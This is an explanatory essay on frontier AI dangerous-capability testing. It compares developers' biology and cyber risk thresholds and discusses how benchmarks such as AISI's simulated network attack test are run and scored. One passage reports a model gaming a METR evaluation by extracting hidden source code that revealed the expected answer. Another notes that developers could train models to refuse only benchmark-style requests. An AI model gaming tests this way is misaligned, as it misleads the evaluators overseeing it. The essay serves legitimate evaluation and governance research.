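# Whether common tests for dangerous AI capabilities help without shared thresholds for action

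## From a test score to a safety decision

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattack or biological weapons. A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures one such ability. Suppose two developers run the same hazard benchmark, marked out of 100, and both models score 40. The first developer has promised to act at 30, so it sells access only to customers it has vetted and monitors what they do. The second has promised to act at 50, so it opens its model to the public. Both developers have kept their promises, and their models are equally capable by this measure, but a person who wants help with an attack will go to the second developer.

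Several proposals would have all developers run a common suite of hazard benchmarks under the same conditions. The two developers in the example already do this, but they disagree about what score should trigger action.

A developer runs a test, obtains a score, and compares it with a threshold, which is a level the developer set in advance. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must apply a safeguard, which is any measure that limits the harm a capable model can do. Safeguards include restricting access, monitoring, and protecting the model weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Developers can share any of their tests, scores, thresholds, and safeguards, or keep them to themselves.

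| Link | Private form | Common form |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Each developer writes its own tasks and chooses the tools and computing budget | All developers run the same tasks in the same way |
| Score | Each developer reports in its own terms, or keeps the result internal | All developers report on one scale |
| Threshold | Each developer decides which level calls for action | All developers accept at least the same minimum |
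| Safeguard | Each developer decides what to do at that level | The same level brings the same minimum protection everywhere |

Two kinds of document record these steps. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear, so it covers the third and fourth links. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, including its safety test results. Checking a decision therefore requires comparing the score in the system card with the threshold in the safety framework.

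Real thresholds are rarely as simple as "act at 30". Most are capability thresholds, which describe, usually in a sentence, a level of ability at which the developer accepts that stronger safeguards are necessary. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own framework, the first of its models to do so. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, whereas the "High" level below it mainly governs release. The threshold's wording includes no pass mark, and OpenAI made a judgment after gathering evidence and running further evaluations. The company had already paused certain work in August because Astra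 might have reached the threshold, as the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* recounts.

It helps to distinguish the threshold from the trigger, which is the test result or finding that counts as reaching it. Two developers could use the same wording for a threshold and still disagree about what evidence would show that it had been reached.

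xAI has come closer to a plain number. It accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. But this figure measures how often the model complies with a forbidden request, which is a different thing from how much it knows. A very capable model that refuses reliably would pass. The number belongs at the far end of the chain, where a developer checks whether its safeguards work.

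Many frameworks include a check of that sort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed its members' practice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) and found two thresholds used in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer uses an acceptable deployment threshold to decide whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a company commit now to measures against abilities that no model yet has, without putting those measures in place before they are needed.

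### Computing power, capability, outcome or risk

Thresholds can be based on things other than capability. An earlier Frontier Model Forum brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), set out four options.

A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers build capable models with less computing power, so a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model. It can also catch large harmless ones. The Forum would use it at most as a first filter.

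At the other extreme, a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe the harm itself can be. Aviation regulators take this approach when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, drawing on long records of flights and failures. Frontier AI has no such record, and the harm depends on what hostile people choose to do, which is harder to estimate than metal fatigue. Someone also has to decide how much harm is too much, and official definitions differ considerably. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The UK's National Risk Register uses the word "catastrophic" only for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. These definitions serve different purposes, but they leave developers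 without a single official number to adopt.

Meta starts with outcomes it considers intolerable, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, and describes scenarios that would lead to them. Its assessors then ask whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This lets them consider the eventual harm without having to estimate its probability.

Most developers chose capability thresholds. These are more directly related to harm than thresholds based on computing power, and testers can measure a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk. The Forum calls this choice an "effective compromise". Its members wrote several of the frameworks it describes, so this is partly the industry explaining its own choice, though the reasoning seems sound. But capability thresholds leave out the context in which a model is deployed. A model that can write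 clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen has that ability whether ten vetted laboratories can use it or anyone can download it, but the danger to the public is very different.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI bases its cyber thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its own on additional expected harm. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, even if both companies agreed on every test result.

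Many thresholds also need a baseline because they concern uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. Under a static standard, the developer picks a date and measures uplift against the tools people had then. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, uses the tools available in 2021. Under a marginal standard, the developer counts only what its model adds to everything already on the market, including rival models.

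A marginal standard is more responsive, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose five developers release models in turn, each raising an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points over what was already available, and each developer has promised to act at an increase of 5 points. None of them acts, and the attacker's chance rises by 10 points. The static standard avoids this, but it holds a careful developer to a limit that its competitors may have passed long ago. Under either standard, what other companies release affects how well a privately chosen threshold works.

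### How each company came to set its own

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Much of the push to adopt them came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

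The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company would explain how it had chosen its thresholds, take input from trusted actors (including its home government, where appropriate) and describe how its safeguards would keep risk within them. If no safeguards could do that, it would not develop or release the model. Each company could base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model would be released. The only general condition was that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The text did not require companies to set their thresholds at the same level or use the same tests.

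A day later, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on the level at which risks become severe.

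METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of them, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. All twelve companies promised safeguards on release, including the three without thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to testing in a way that brings out a model's full ability, which is a weakness because a threshold is no use if the test underestimates what the model can do.

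The count of nine out of twelve is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because METR counted whether a policy contained a capability threshold, not how demanding the threshold was. G42's biology threshold is the point at which an AI's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". This describes a topic as much as a level of capability, yet it counts the same as several long and specific definitions from other companies. METR stressed that each policy takes a distinct approach.

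The count also predates recent policy changes. METR published this edition on 9 December 2025, and Anterola and colleagues were still relying on its figures in July 2026. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic put version 3.3 into effect in May 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework that August. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

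Regulators have so far followed the Seoul pattern of letting developers set their own thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

### What a common test would change

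If every frontier developer adopted the same test suite, ran it the same way and published the scores, but none changed its safety framework, would any model get stronger safeguards as a result?

One argument is that common tests help even without shared thresholds, because comparable scores are useful in themselves. In the opening example, a regulator or a large customer could see that one company has withheld a model no more capable than the one its rival sells openly, and could ask the rival why. Without a common test, the rival could always reply that the two scores mean different things. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) allows for this view by calling for common measurements as an aid to collective action.

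The other answer is that the scores will do little until developers agree on which score requires action. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts a weaker trigger, the others come under pressure to match it. They propose a common floor, a minimum trigger that binds every company but that any company may tighten for itself. A floor at 35 would have forced the second developer in the example to act, while the first would still have acted at 30. A floor at 45 would have changed nothing for either model, so agreement helps only if the level is low enough to change what developers do. Anterola and colleagues also want a shared way of measuring, but they doubt the value of common tests without a common trigger.

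OpenAI has argued this side too. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, the company describes pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A company that has paused gains if its rivals have to pause too, but the complaint still identifies a gap in common testing. OpenAI could have learned from comparable scores how capable the other laboratories' models were, but not what those laboratories planned to do at that level of capability.

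Developers that share a threshold can still apply different safeguards to equally capable models if their tests differ. Suppose two developers both promise to act at a score of 30, but each uses a private test. One gives its model less time and fewer tools, so a model that could score 40 scores only 25 and doesn't trigger the promised action. Whether shared tests or shared thresholds would help more depends on how far apart the developers' private thresholds are, how much their private tests distort the scores, and whether outsiders with comparable scores can make a company act on them.

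## What a common test suite achieves by itself

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already runs something close to a common suite. It puts models from several developers through the same cyberattack tests and publishes many of the results, without setting a pass mark. Such scores can still help a developer compare a new model with an older one, show how fast the field is advancing, reveal release decisions that look unusual, and serve as a warning to network defenders. But these uses require comparable scores, and two runs of the same test can differ a good deal.

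### The Last Ones

One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines divided into four sections. The model starts with access to the network, as if an earlier break-in had worked, and must get through a chain of 32 steps that ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the standard version a model gets ten attempts and can use up to 100 million tokens on each. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they give a rough measure of how much computing it does.)

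AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and how many of its attempts reach the end. According to TechInformed, the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has probably done less than half of the work. The network is also an easier target than many real ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the network has no active defenders and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

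The table combines AISI's results with figures that Anterola and colleagues collected, including those in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. The last three rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
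|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7, on 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15, only 5 with the full budget |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | about 11 | 0 of 10, only 5 with the full budget |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), OpenAI's system card | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's report | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
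| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), open weights | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026), open weights | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models by August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best |

No model had finished the test before April 2026. By August, four closed models and Kimi K3 had finished it. People can use closed models only through the developer's own service, but Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3, planned to let anyone download the model's weights.

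### Why one model can have two scores

Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model. The first finished 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that Anthropic then provided a newer checkpoint, which finished 6. Anterola and colleagues give Mythos Preview only one row, which combines the first checkpoint's 22 steps with the newer one's 6 completions and so matches neither version.

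The two counts for GPT-5.5 are harder to explain, and AISI's report gives no explanation. They may differ only by chance. A model with a true 25% chance of finishing would finish exactly twice in about 28% of ten-attempt tests and exactly three times in about 25%. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a result of 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%.

The same caution applies to the jump from 3 to 6. If both Mythos checkpoints had a 45% chance of finishing on each attempt, a gap of three or more would still appear about a quarter of the time. Results on AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, are stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, because the first checkpoint never completed it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

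Ten attempts are enough to distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-4o, but not to rank two models that perform similarly. More attempts would help, and at AISI's published prices, they aren't very expensive. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so a hundred would cost about $8,500.

### What a suite has to fix

For two developers' scores to be comparable, the suite has to specify which model checkpoint to test, the number of attempts, the token budget, the test harness (the software and tools the model works with), how to treat cheating, and whether safeguards are on.

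The token budget greatly affects test results. Anterola and colleagues report that raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the test on fewer than 30 million tokens. On a budget of 10 million, Mythos Preview and GPT-4o would therefore both have had zero full completions.

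A small token budget can also change the ranking. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested, and it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11. GLM-5.2 then stalled, while Opus 4.6 reached step 16 on average, so a tester who stopped both models early would have rated them equal.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how general this effect is by giving up to 12 models much larger compute budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. Larger budgets made a big difference in cybersecurity and mathematics but almost none on a set of medical questions. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so tests with a low fixed budget will tend to understate capabilities most for the models people are most worried about.

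The rules for retries also mattered. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts added 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report results over a wide range of budgets and compare models at the same budget. Low-budget results indicate what an attacker with little money could do, and high-budget results indicate what a well-funded one could do.

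Scores on the same benchmark can be impossible to compare when the harness or the choice of tasks differs. Anterola and colleagues give two figures for CyberGym, in which models must produce working demonstrations of real software flaws. The best result in a public study on all 1,507 tasks was about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks, using its own harness. Part of that gap must be progress, since GPT-5.5 is a newer model, but nobody can tell how much.

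Models also cheat, and testers have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR could not drop the cheating attempts either, because that left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

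Neither rule is obviously right for a hazard benchmark. A model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the task, though breaking into a file it was not supposed to read is itself a cyber skill. Comparing results depends on every developer following the same rule.

Safeguards raise a similar choice. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models to measure the most that the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. If the agencies had left the American safeguards on, those models might have refused and scored close to zero, and Kimi K3 would have looked like the most capable attacker. That might have been a fair description for a member of the public who wants help with an attack. A suite could usefully report scores with and without safeguards, as long as it labels them.

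### Four uses for comparable scores

A developer can save a lot of work by comparing a new model with one that has already been fully assessed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes two arguments that such a comparison can support. The first is that the new model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. The second is that it is about as capable as one that specific safeguards have made safe, and it will get the same safeguards. The developer can begin during training by measuring how well the model predicts the next piece of scientific or technical text (its perplexity).

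Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5 with its own earlier models. On tests such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack), Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview. A common suite would let companies compare their models with each other's, which would be most useful to a new company with no earlier models of its own.

This use needs no shared threshold, but it relies on an earlier verdict, and any mistake in that verdict carries over to the new model. The Forum warns that the method becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small rise in a benchmark score may correspond to a meaningful rise in danger. The second argument fails for open-weight models. Even if an open model scores about the same as a closed one that its developer monitors, the open model's developer can't monitor the copies that people download.

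Comparable scores also show the trend across developers, which no company can see from only its own models. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not say whether this was the start of a new, faster trend.

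AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep these results comparable over time, though it knows this understates what the models can do. The limit also flattens the trend, which was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens for models released over the past year. The suite is also running out of hard tasks. It contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. So the direction of the trend is much better established than its exact speed. AISI found a similar rate, a doubling every 4.2 months, in its analysis of METR's separate results on software tasks.

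Outsiders can also use common scores to question a developer's decision, as in the opening example, and Mythos Preview is a real case. Anthropic said it did not make Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The first checkpoint's results on The Last Ones were almost the same as GPT-5.5's, so outsiders can reasonably ask why Anthropic held its model back if OpenAI did not. The reason might be that the models differ on tests of other skills, or that one company has better safeguards.

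Fourth, common tests give governments and defenders some warning, and this benefit hardly depends on the developer's own threshold. AISI tracks cyber capabilities partly to inform governments, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. If a company learns that models can now take over weakly defended networks, it can install security updates and tighten access controls without waiting for any AI developer to act.

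The gap between closed and open models is especially useful for this purpose. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the gap as time to prepare before abilities once available only under a developer's control may be available without the same safeguards. They may also be cheaper to use, since AISI estimated that a full run of The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, roughly half the price of one with Opus 4.6.

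AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict how quickly open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Soon afterwards, the open model Kimi K3 came closer to matching them. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The best closed models now finish it most of the time.

### What car crash tests suggest

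All of these uses depend on someone responding to the scores. Hazard benchmarks are too new to have much of a record of this, but car safety ratings have a long one, which is partly encouraging.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, introduced a test in which the driver's-side front corner of a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The law did not require cars to pass, but by 2016 thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of nearly a hundred models, and around three-quarters of those then earned the top rating.

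The Institute then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating for protecting the driver. Only one did well enough to earn that rating for the passenger. This is fairly good evidence that the published ratings caused the earlier improvements, because a general advance in car design would have protected both sides. It also shows how narrowly some manufacturers had responded. AI developers could do something similar by training a model to refuse the kinds of request in a common suite but not close variants of them.

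Car safety ratings also correlate with injuries on the road. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall, 2002) compared how the occupants of each car fared in Swedish two-car crashes. Cars with three or four stars in the European rating scheme were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Nobody has enough data on AI-assisted attacks to check whether results on The Last Ones correlate with real harm in the same way.

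The incentives are different too. A car buyer who compares ratings is usually protecting herself and her family, so a manufacturer can lose sales by scoring badly. Most people who buy access to an AI model are unlikely to be victims of an attack made with it. Some may prefer a model with a higher hazard score, since the skills that help it break into a network also help it find flaws in the buyer's own software. Publishing a high score could therefore help sell the model. Governments, insurers and large customers with networks to protect might put pressure on developers instead, but they would have to decide to do so.

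Independent testing is also harder to secure for AI models than for cars. A crash-test laboratory can buy a car from a dealer without the manufacturer's consent. AISI needs the developer's help to test a closed model before release or with the safeguards switched off, and developers don't always provide it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI after allowing it to test Mythos 5. Testers can download an open-weight model without permission once it is released, but so can everyone else, and the developer can't recall it.

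### From a score to a release decision

Even if developers solved all of these problems and everyone accepted that Kimi K3 finishes The Last Ones about one time in ten, that score could not establish whether Moonshot should keep the model's weights private. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the result that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. They did not conclude that Moonshot should withhold the weights.

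Two people can accept this test result and still disagree about whether to release the model. One might consider the release acceptable because the model fails nine times out of ten on a network with no defenders. The other might reply that an attacker can keep trying and that many networks are badly defended. If each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. They disagree about how many people would use the model this way, how much damage they would do, and how much of that damage is tolerable in exchange for an open model. Anterola and colleagues would settle part of the argument with a rule that any completion rate reliably above zero triggers stronger safeguards, but developers would have to agree to that rule separately from the test.

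## Similar results, different risk levels and safeguards

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a new model that finished The Last Ones in about three of every ten attempts. OpenAI classed its model, GPT-5.5, as "High" for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic took the stronger action of not making its model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, although its safety policy had no cyber threshold.

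Nobody could have worked out either decision from the score, partly because the big developers have written quite different thresholds. The differences are easiest to see in biology, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each set a threshold.

### Biological thresholds

OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry concerns help given to novices. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in the AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches this level if it gives someone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

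Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds. The lower one covers known kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. These people are similar to OpenAI's novices, but Anthropic's threshold also includes using the weapon. Read literally, a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but not spread it would reach OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Anthropic gives no baseline for this threshold.

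The higher threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Such a team would normally also have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and a model reaches the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. The comparison is with a world where the best available AI models date from 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match the danger it was worried about.

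Google defines its thresholds by the harm a model could help cause. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if, in scenarios Google has developed, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked capability level" for a material risk of attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. The thresholds themselves don't give figures for "severe" or "significant".

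OpenAI's baseline holds every tool at its 2021 level, while Google's seems to exclude only generative AI. The two sound almost the same because few people had a useful chatbot in 2021. But if DNA synthesis and ordinary laboratory equipment get cheaper, Google's baseline rises and OpenAI's does not.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a developer acts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a novice would have a 1% chance of making a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021, a 2% chance with today's tools but no generative AI, and a 3% chance with the best AI models of 2023. A new model raises the chance to 6%. The increase is 5, 4 or 3 percentage points, depending on the baseline. If three developers had promised to act when the increase reached 4 points, but each used a different baseline, two would act and one wouldn't, even though they agreed on every measurement.

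### Cyber thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the industry's thresholds for cyberattack. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't specify an attacker or a baseline for either level.

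Google has a single cyber threshold, which also depends on additional expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google doesn't specify who the attacker is. Anterola and colleagues think this threshold and OpenAI's "High" describe roughly the same harm, but they find no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" at Google or Anthropic.

Anthropic's policy once treated the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as a concern, but the company said it did not yet know exactly where the threshold should lie or which safeguards should follow. It dropped this category in February 2026 without settling either question, and version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold. Jackson and colleagues point to a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts AI-enabled cyber offence into risk tiers but doesn't explicitly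 link them to thresholds.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the developer has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | A capability: meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | A capability: significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
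| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | A capability: the model replaces a world-leading specialist |
| Google, biology, tracked level | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | An outcome: material risk of significant harm |
| Google, biology, critical level | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | An outcome: additional expected harm at severe scale |
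| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Not stated | A capability: the model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not stated | Not stated | A capability: the model breaks into well-defended systems without human guidance |
| Google, cyber | Not stated | No generative AI | An outcome: additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | – | – |

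Smaller developers also define risk levels differently. Amazon asks what a moderately skilled attacker could do with the model beyond what other publicly available research and tools already allow, so its baseline changes as rivals release new research and tools. Microsoft's "High" level concerns attackers of low to medium skill.

The companies also recommend different safeguards at these levels. For both its biological and its cyber critical levels, Google recommends protecting model weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not against the strongest states. In the cyber case, it reasons that defenders can adapt to a stolen model, so stricter security wouldn't justify slowing innovation. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole would probably need something close to the fourth of the RAND think tank's five security levels, which is well above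 what Google recommends. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is to extend the protections it already uses for known weapons to a wider range of requests.

### Why the thresholds contain so few numbers

None of the thresholds in the table includes a pass mark on a test. Anthropic's reason is that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

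Google comes closer to a numerical threshold with its "alert thresholds". It runs early-warning tests on a model and investigates when the model reaches an alert threshold, which may be based on test results and expert opinion. Most investigations should lead to safeguards. But if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level, it may respond by changing the alert threshold. The framework doesn't state the alert thresholds, so outsiders can't tell when a model has reached one.

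*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that OpenAI's framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations, which readers have to look for in the system cards.

Even a threshold with numbers can require judgment. Magic, a small developer, would count a model as critical if it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less. A model would also count as critical if it gave a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. Someone still has to decide what a substantial chance is and how to measure it without attacking real infrastructure.

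Anthropic found it hard to keep a numerical promise. Its first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between the models it had tested and the larger ones it might soon have. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. It rewrote the policy to reflect this. A number that nobody can measure is arguably worse than an honest description, because it suggests more precision than the tests can support.

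*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed review of the frameworks to date, examines how far the industry is from using numbers. It scores twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting passages and the reasoning. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

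The companies scored particularly low on defining how much risk is acceptable. All twelve scored below 25%, often because their thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A company that combined the best practices in the industry would still score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation more broadly, so companies can't fix this part of their frameworks just by borrowing from each other. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

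These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgment. The review checks whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company with strict but unpublished internal limits would get no credit for them. The review came out before Anthropic and Google rewrote their frameworks in 2026, but the new versions still describe their biological and cyber thresholds in words, so the complaint about missing numbers still applies to those thresholds.

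California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. It is hard to prove that a company ignored a threshold if the threshold is so vague that reasonable people can disagree about whether the model reached it.

### GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, OpenAI, which had a cyber threshold, placed GPT-5.5 at "High" and added safeguards, as its framework required. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the same month, five days after version 3.1 of its policy took effect. The policy's list of thresholds did not include one for cyber, so it did not require Anthropic to hold the model back for its hacking skills. Anthropic held it back anyway, citing the model's large increase in capabilities.

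The company that had promised restraint showed less of it, contrary to what a simple reading of the threshold texts would suggest. The case is good evidence that a developer can act strongly without a threshold. Version 3.1 had clarified that Anthropic could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it.

Still, when Anthropic acts at its own discretion, outsiders can't tell whether it would treat an equally capable model the same way next time, or what would have to change before it opened such a model to everyone. They can at least compare OpenAI's model with a published description, however loose. A defender of Anthropic might answer that a promise is worth little if competition will force the company to break it. GovAI made roughly this point about version 3.0, preferring honesty about a company's constraints to commitments it won't follow in practice.

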